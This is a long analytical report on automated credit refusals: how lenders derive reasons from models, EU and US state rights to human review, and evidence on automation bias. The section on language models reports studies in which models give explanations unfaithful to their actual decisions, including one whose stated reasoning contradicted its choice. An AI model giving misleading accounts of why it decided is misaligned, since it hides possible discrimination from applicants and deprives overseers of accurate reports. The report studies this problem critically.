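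Nair and colleagues therefore combine overlapping factors into single groups. Late payments then account for 76% and credit age for 30%. The total exceeds 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour. Grouping also keeps the model from scoring impossible records, such as one where the lender has replaced a card's balance and limit but kept the old percentage used.

When a model's inputs overlap, the reasons for a refusal can also depend on which of several similar models the lender uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested this with 10,000 simulated loan applications, which contained five related measures of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated factors. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models supplied it.

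That figure probably overstates the problem for real letters. If the model switches from "salary" to "bonus", a lender that groups both under "income" would send the same reason. The study also found no such instability in data from Lending Club, an American online lender, where the related factors differed more in importance.

### From a number to a sentence

The lender still has to describe the leading factors in words, and a group's Shapley value does not determine the wording. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large value for card borrowing could reflect a high balance, a low limit or a high percentage used. The applicant who used 53% of the limit had about twice the balance of similar people who passed, but much the same limit. "Proportion of card limit used" is therefore a better description than "card borrowing".

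A refusal letter can give an accurate reason that still misleads the applicant. The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and this was the second-largest reason for the low score when compared with the random group. The simulation deliberately made newer accounts less risky for people with high card use. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against someone, so the letter could give only "age of oldest account", and the applicant would almost certainly think the account was too new.

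Nair and colleagues would rule out models like this. They want lenders to build expert knowledge into their models, for example that a longer credit history should never increase the predicted risk. If a lender then gave "age of oldest account" as a reason for refusal, it could only mean that the account was too new.

The factors with the largest Shapley values are also not always the ones most worth fixing. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 units equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the card-use figure is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 units, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. A letter with four reasons would avoid the problem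 here because it would list every factor.

Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed has the opposite weakness. Suppose a lender applies a single penalty if an applicant has a recent bankruptcy, an unpaid court judgment, or both. For an applicant with both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would treat neither as a reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes a related problem with refusals under fixed rules: if several reasons would each be enough for a refusal, an applicant can fix the one in her letter and be refused again.

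### How often explanation methods disagree

Lenders do not have to use the exact calculation described above. Research on credit scoring mostly studies two software methods, SHAP and LIME, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). SHAP calculates or estimates Shapley values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.

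LIME and SHAP often pick similar factors but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors. Agreement on the order of those eight was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the model as a whole, so we can't tell from them how many individual letters would change. On a German credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten factors with the SHAP methods.

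A single method can also give different reasons for the same applicant. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on the same model, case and prediction, and found that the top factors, including the first, changed substantially. The results vary because common versions of SHAP save time by sampling combinations of factors at random. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated SHAP and LIME highly unstable on home-equity loan data, where both scored below 0.50 on its robustness measure.

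The evidence is mixed on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. The German credit study rated LIME the most stable of the methods it tested, but in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs.

A lender can eliminate the random variation by grouping its factors and calculating the Shapley values exactly. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups, which took only 64 predictions for each comparison. Differences between methods are harder to eliminate, because each method measures something slightly different. An examiner could check a lender's reasons by recalculating a sample with another reasonable method and looking closely at the letters whose reasons changed.

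### Whether simpler models predict worse

Lenders could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model whose workings they can read directly. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

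Some evidence supports the objection. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods. In it, models that combine many smaller ones beat logistic regression, the basis of most scorecards, by 3 to 5 AUC points, which could be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

Logistic regression is no longer the only readable choice. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the results, much as a scorecard adds points, but with values that change more smoothly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as about as accurate as leading black-box methods, though not specifically for loans. Other researchers have added rules from decision trees to logistic regression.

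Restricting a complex model need not make it less accurate either. Nair and colleagues trained two neural networks on 50,000 simulated card customers and required one to follow expert knowledge about six factors. The restricted network scored 0.797 on new data and the unrestricted one scored 0.787, though the difference is small and the data were simulated.

Before choosing a black-box model, a lender should therefore check how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. If the loss is small, there seems to be little justification for giving applicants less reliable reasons. Even with a readable model, though, the top reason for a refusal can depend on the comparison group, as it did with the scorecard at the start of this section.

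### When a language model judges the file

Suppose a lender gives a language model a car-loan applicant's form, bank statements and rent record, and asks it whether to lend and why. The model recommends a refusal and lists missed rent payments and a short time in her job as the reasons. The lender could copy these reasons into its letter, but the model generates them as text, and they may not match the factors that led to its recommendation.

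Researchers call this match faithfulness and can test it by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a detail to a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. A faithful explanation should mention the detail if the answer changed and leave it out if not. The study rewards models during training for explanations that pass this test.

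Results for existing models are mixed. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) asked models to make decisions from tables of data, including credit data, and to rank the factors they used. It compared those rankings with how much the models relied on each factor. The correlation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

The same study found that models' stated rankings followed the true patterns in the data more closely than their decisions did. This is worrying for a lender, because the reasons in a refusal letter could look more sensible than the decision behind them.

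*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the best evidence that a model's explanations do contain real information about how it decides. It tested whether reading a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. The explanations helped for every model tested, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

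The study also found serious failures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders in a question about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice contradicted its explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question. A credit model that treated men and women differently in this way could discriminate unlawfully while producing lawful reasons.

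These studies used models that are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations did not reliably improve with size once models were moderately capable, so a lender should not assume that a stronger model gives truer reasons. There is also little research on lending. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) appears to be the first study to check language models' reasons against SHAP values on financial data. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) made a similar comparison with three small models, whose AUC for predicting loan repayment was only 0.59 to 0.67.

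Regulation B requires the lender's letter to describe the factors actually considered, and a language model's own list of reasons is weak evidence of what those were. The letter must give the principal reasons, so naming a true but minor factor would not be enough, even if the lender argued that the model "considered" everything in the file it was given. The EU's right to an explanation raises the same difficulty.

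Loan officers do not always know why they refused someone either, as lenders could fairly point out. Under the commentary, an officer's reasons should be based on the factors the officer "actually reviewed", but in practice a regulator may have to take the officer's word for it. A lender has less excuse for not checking a language model's reasons, because it can run the same file again with one fact changed, whereas an officer would remember the first decision.

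To check the reasons for a refusal, the lender could sort the facts in the file into five groups and run the model on all 32 versions of the file in which each group has either the applicant's values or a baseline's. The model may give different answers to the same file, so the lender might run each version 20 times, which makes 640 runs for one refusal. It should keep the instructions the same, because asking a model for its reasons can change its decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns. This would work for income or missed payments, but it is much harder to remove the influence of an applicant's letter explaining why she fell behind on her rent.

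It would be safer to use the language model to extract figures from the documents and leave the decision to a scorecard, so that the lender could find the reasons by subtraction. The model could then draft the letter, and an employee could check that the letter named the right factors. The reasons would accurately describe the score, but the score could still be wrong if the model had misread a payslip.

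## When can a refused person demand that a human reconsider?

A borrower who is refused because software misread her payslip needs a person to reconsider her application. EU law often entitles her to demand this. US federal law does not, but Colorado law will from 1 January 2027, with conditions. California's new rules start on the same day but will probably not cover most ordinary consumer loans.

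### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can violate it even if nobody objects.

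The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

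When a law authorises an automated decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Germany's data protection act, for example, lets insurers decide claims automatically if they grant the claimant's request. If software applies a binding fee schedule for medical treatment and the insurer does not pay in full, the claimant can demand human intervention. The German approach is close to the American state laws under which software may approve care but not refuse it.

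A bank would probably rely on the contract exception. European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly and expect the bank to show that a less intrusive method would not work. A bank with 5,000 applications a day could argue this more easily than one with ten. If no exception applies, the bank should not have left the decision to software, and the applicant can complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation.

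### What counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party revised the regulators' main guidance in 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it. The guidance requires human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

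The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers could invoke the rules on automated decisions.

The guidelines set a similar standard for the employee who intervenes after a refusal. That employee must also consider any new information the refused person provides. A borrower in Germany could send her payslip again, and the bank would have to compare it with the income its software recorded. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request for human intervention, with up to two more months for complex cases.

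### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

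The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The court worried that if only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant might not get an explanation of the score from either the lender or the agency. The agency would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender usually would not know how the agency had calculated it.

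The court did not specify how closely a lender must follow the score. A bank that refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants below its cut-off almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but one whose officers approve 300 of the 1,000 after reading their bank statements might not. How often people disagree with the software matters more here than in judging whether a physician's review was real, because the court's test concerns the score's influence, not its accuracy.

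The ruling also leaves a practical problem. If the agency made the automated decision, the applicant can ask the agency for human intervention, but the agency cannot grant the loan. Even if she gets a better score, she may still have to persuade the bank to reconsider. It is also unclear whether the same reasoning covers a bank whose loan officers rely on the bank's own model, because the case involved two organisations. The concern about evasion would be much the same, but the bank could at least explain its own score.

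### What the applicant can find out

To contest a decision properly, a person needs to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her finances as too weak. The credit agency would not explain its assessment properly.

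In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

This could help the borrower with the misread payslip. If the bank told her that its model had used a monthly income of €320 and that €2,000 would have been enough, she would see the error at once. An American denial notice does not have to state the income the model used.

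An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot exclude access to all trade secrets in advance.

Regulators have also enforced the duty to explain. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card applicant with a high income and a good credit record. The bank had given him only general information about scoring.

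### Two newer EU rights

Both of those explanations depend on the decision being solely automated, but the explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act does not. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with an exception for critical infrastructure. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

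Article 86 does not entitle a refused borrower to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its start date is open to argument because the Digital Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but relies on it to define which systems are high-risk. It is safer to assume that borrowers will be able to use Article 86 from 2 December 2027.

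The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives refused applicants a stronger right. Under Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender must explain the assessment, including its logic and risks, and let her give her view. If she asks, it must also review the assessment and the lending decision. Lenders must tell refused applicants about this right.

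The word "involves" makes this right much harder to avoid than the one in Article 22. A lender cannot avoid it by having an officer approve the refusal, however carefully, because the software was still part of the assessment.

EU countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including car loans, but not mortgages. Unlike the GDPR, it takes effect through national laws. If a country is late passing its law, a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank, though she keeps her rights under the GDPR.

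In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would end the argument over whether a bank needs automation, but the bank would still have to offer human intervention afterwards. The present article applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new text.

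### Colorado's notice, correction and review

Colorado's law applies to technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. It covers refusals and some offers on worse terms, so a borrower may have rights in Colorado even when she accepts a counteroffer and has no right to reasons under federal credit law.

The lender must give notice before it uses the technology, but a prominent notice on its website is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

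She can then ask how to obtain her data and correct factual errors, such as the misread income. She cannot use this right to correct a score, prediction or opinion. Correcting the income does not by itself oblige the lender to decide again, so she has to ask for human review if she wants a new decision.

The reviewer needs to know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November. The company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. The ban on AI assistance is a strong safeguard against a second employee repeating the software's conclusion, though 45 days is a long wait for someone who needs a car to get to work.

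A lender can still refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) lists relevant factors, including the possible harm to the consumer, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified staff. The lender must support its refusal with specific evidence.

A large bank would probably struggle to justify refusing to have a person review a denied application for a $20,000 car loan. An online lender with no loan officers could more plausibly argue that it has nobody qualified to do the review. But accepting that argument too readily would reward lenders for having no one to correct their software, so the attorney general would have good reason to ask why the lender had not hired or contracted a reviewer.

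The adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower may have rights when software rejects her request for a repayment plan, long after the bank approved the loan. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gave the example of a bank that sends a credit card debt to collections because software predicts that the customer is unlikely to repay.

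### Exemptions and enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's new AI law has no general exemption for banks. It dropped the 2024 law's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated organisations, as Mondaq's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* explains.

Colorado's new law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's separate law against unfair discrimination by algorithms. It also exempts most health plans and health care providers, because it excludes organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. This exemption does not cover hiring, and providers qualify only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A hospital that uses AI to decide who qualifies for financial assistance must still tell patients how to request a correction or, where applicable, a human review.

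Patients who want to challenge a refusal of care therefore depend mainly on insurance appeals. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes an October letter in which the Department of Law said that state and local governments are also outside the law. Public benefits are among the law's listed subjects, though, and a private company that makes decisions about them could still fall under it.

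Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before taking action. This requirement lasts until 2030 and does not apply to companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. A borrower whose lender ignores her request can complain to him, but the law gives her no new right to sue.

The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind his office or define the phrase. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of companies' duties. Companies do have little time to prepare, but most of the duties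 have been in the statute since May.

### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy agency took a narrower approach. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

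- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules do not apply to a business that meets all three conditions. Any other business must tell people about the technology before using it and, on request, explain how it processed their information and reached the outcome. It must also either let them opt out and have the decision made another way, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. Exceptions apply to some decisions about hiring, admissions and work. According to National Law Review, the business has 10 business days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it, which may be extended by another 45.

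The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance as a separate category.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That law covers information people provide when they apply for personal credit, even if the lender turns them down. Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules On Implicit Bias Risks & Cyber Security Audits* describes the rules under the CCPA as particularly significant for financial companies, which seems overstated for consumer loans.

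The car buyer's application would therefore probably be exempt. A plumber seeking a business loan in his own name might have more protection, because the federal law covers only personal, family and household finance. Health information covered by HIPAA is also exempt. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers some of the data that California's excludes.

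### Could federal law override these rights?

The President cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so Executive Order 14365 calls for legislation that would override many state AI laws. One such attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In Colorado, the immediate obstacle to enforcement is xAI's lawsuit. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened a few weeks later, according to AI CERTs. The new statute has removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination that xAI mainly attacked. But xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an order against the new law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The law's 1 January start date does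 not change, so lenders still have reason to be ready by then.

Lenders might also challenge part of Colorado's disclosure rules under an older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which overrides some state requirements on notices about decisions based on credit reports. That argument would be weaker against the right to human review, because that right is not a notice requirement.

National banks have a broader argument against Colorado's law. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that federal banking law can override a state consumer finance law that significantly interferes with a national bank's powers. Courts must decide whether a state law does so by comparing it with the laws in earlier cases. A bank could argue that mandatory reviews interfere with its lending, but Colorado could answer that its law lets banks decline reviews that are not commercially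 reasonable. No court has decided whether federal banking law overrides Colorado's law.

### One refused borrower under each law

Suppose software records a woman's income as a tenth of what she earns and refuses her a car loan. The table shows what she could demand in each place, and whether that would change if a loan officer had confirmed the refusal without reading her file.

| Law | What she can demand | Main limit | If an officer had confirmed the refusal unread |
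|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An employee with authority to reconsider | Covers only solely automated decisions | Still covered, if she can establish that the officer had no real influence or the bank cannot show otherwise |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a review of the decision | Depends on national law | No change |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | No right to a new decision; probably usable from December 2027 | No change |
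| Colorado | Correction of her income and a human review | The review must be commercially reasonable; enforcement is on hold | Still covered |
| California | Probably nothing for a personal car loan | Exempts most consumer credit data | No change for her; where the rules apply, the officer would fail the test |
| US federal credit law | The principal reasons for the refusal | No right to a human review | No change |

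### How a token reviewer can defeat the right

A rule limited to solely automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 people a month. An officer who spent ten seconds confirming each refusal could finish in less than three hours. If that were enough to take the decisions outside the rule, the bank could remove all 1,000 people's right to reconsideration.

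Under the European guidelines and California's rules, whether human involvement counts depends on what the officer did. The ten-second confirmation would not count, but an outsider can rarely observe it. The refused person sees only a letter, and the bank can write that "our lending team" made the decision. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an authority can ask the bank for evidence of real involvement.

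Colorado puts the burden on the company more directly. If the decision-maker sees a score or recommendation before or while deciding, the adopted rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. Staney reports that a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the company has departed from the software's output also counts.

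The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) therefore warns companies that human review does not automatically exempt them. It also suggests that few outputs are trivial, since a company would have little reason to use a tool that made no difference.

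Even a conscientious officer can leave an applicant without a remedy. Suppose the officer spends 20 minutes on the woman's file, but it contains only the misread income, so he reasonably refuses the loan. The decision is no longer solely automated, so she loses her Article 22 right to human intervention without having had a chance to point out the mistake. She can have the figure corrected under a separate GDPR right, but that does not oblige the bank to reconsider. In Colorado, the bank might similarly rebut the presumption if the officer had studied enough other information.

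The Consumer Credit Directive handles this case best, because she can still demand a review and bring her payslip. Lenders must sometimes repeat work they have already done carefully, but that seems reasonable because they have to do it only when someone asks.

The second review could also be superficial, as the directive sets few requirements for how thorough it must be. Colorado, by contrast, requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence without using AI. Combining the directive's broad right to a review with Colorado's demanding standards for one would protect borrowers best.

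## Does human review make AI-assisted decisions better?

Laws that require human review assume that the reviewer will notice the system's mistakes, be willing to override it, and override the right decisions. In experiments, people do each of these only some of the time. They usually decide better with an AI system than without one, but when the system is better at the task than they are, people using it often do worse than the system would alone.

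### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers on decisions much like the car loan. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

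About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI reversed it to favour men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

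But even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They picked up some of the AI's bias while ignoring much of its useful information, and they earned no more than people who had no AI. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time.

The result casts doubt on using an on-screen warning to meet the AI Act's clause on automation bias. It does not prove that warnings are useless, because no group used the generic AI without one. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one (about 92% compared with 85% for loans), so people paid for picking good applicants had a reason to follow it.

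Interviews with 13 participants suggest why some reviewers are unwilling to override the AI. The participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials on doctors measure more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations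 for three of the cases.

Physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Some of this gap may not be automation bias, because the second group also lacked good advice in three cases. The study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from being misled.

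An earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

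*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a crossover trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in only 12 of those. These were the model's own mistakes, whereas the other two studies used errors that researchers had planted. Perhaps the model tended to fail in ways that a pathologist can easily see. The studies also covered different tasks, so none of their figures can be taken as the general rate at which doctors miss AI errors.

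How the advice is presented also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and chose whether to keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

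When the system was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, those who thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Still, the result is worrying for laws that rely on clinicians being able to check the basis of a recommendation, because a real source can make a wrong answer seem correct.

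Explanations may not keep reviewers from being misled by bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

### Overriding the wrong decisions

A reviewer who is willing to disagree with the system can still do so in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, so the predictions did not improve their average performance.

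The most detailed evidence from real decisions is about bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

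So some people have judgment that a system lacks. But if a law gives every reviewer the same power to override the system, and those reviewers resemble these judges, most overrides will be bad.

### How people with AI compare with either alone

The best-known summary of earlier research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

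The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they were right 69% of the time. When the same experiment tested bird identification, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

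Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers did only small checks of that work.

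Trials on doctors fit this pattern too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. By 2026, doctors were benefiting more from AI. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

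### Microsoft's study in *Science*

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed cases far more accurately than doctors did. Like a doctor, the system starts with a short description of the patient. Several AI agents then discuss the case, ask for information and order tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

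The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. Specialists or teams usually handle cases as difficult as those from the journal, but the physicians in the study worked alone, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. This is less likely to explain the AI's lead on emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's normal work.

The patients were written records. When a record did not contain the answer to a question, the system that played the patient could invent one, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Clinicians who checked 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. These flaws affected both the doctors and the AI, so they seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

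The study was about diagnosis rather than insurance coverage or credit, and it did not test doctors reviewing the AI's answers. But if a physician is right less than half as often as the system she reviews, it is hard to see why her answer should usually prevail when they disagree.

### When review adds mistakes

The counts published by Chanda and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well doctors review an AI's answers. They imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 answers, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the doctors using it. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, about a third, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, about a tenth.

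Suppose reviewers always correct a third of a system's mistakes and wrongly change a tenth of its right answers. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Mistakes before review | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
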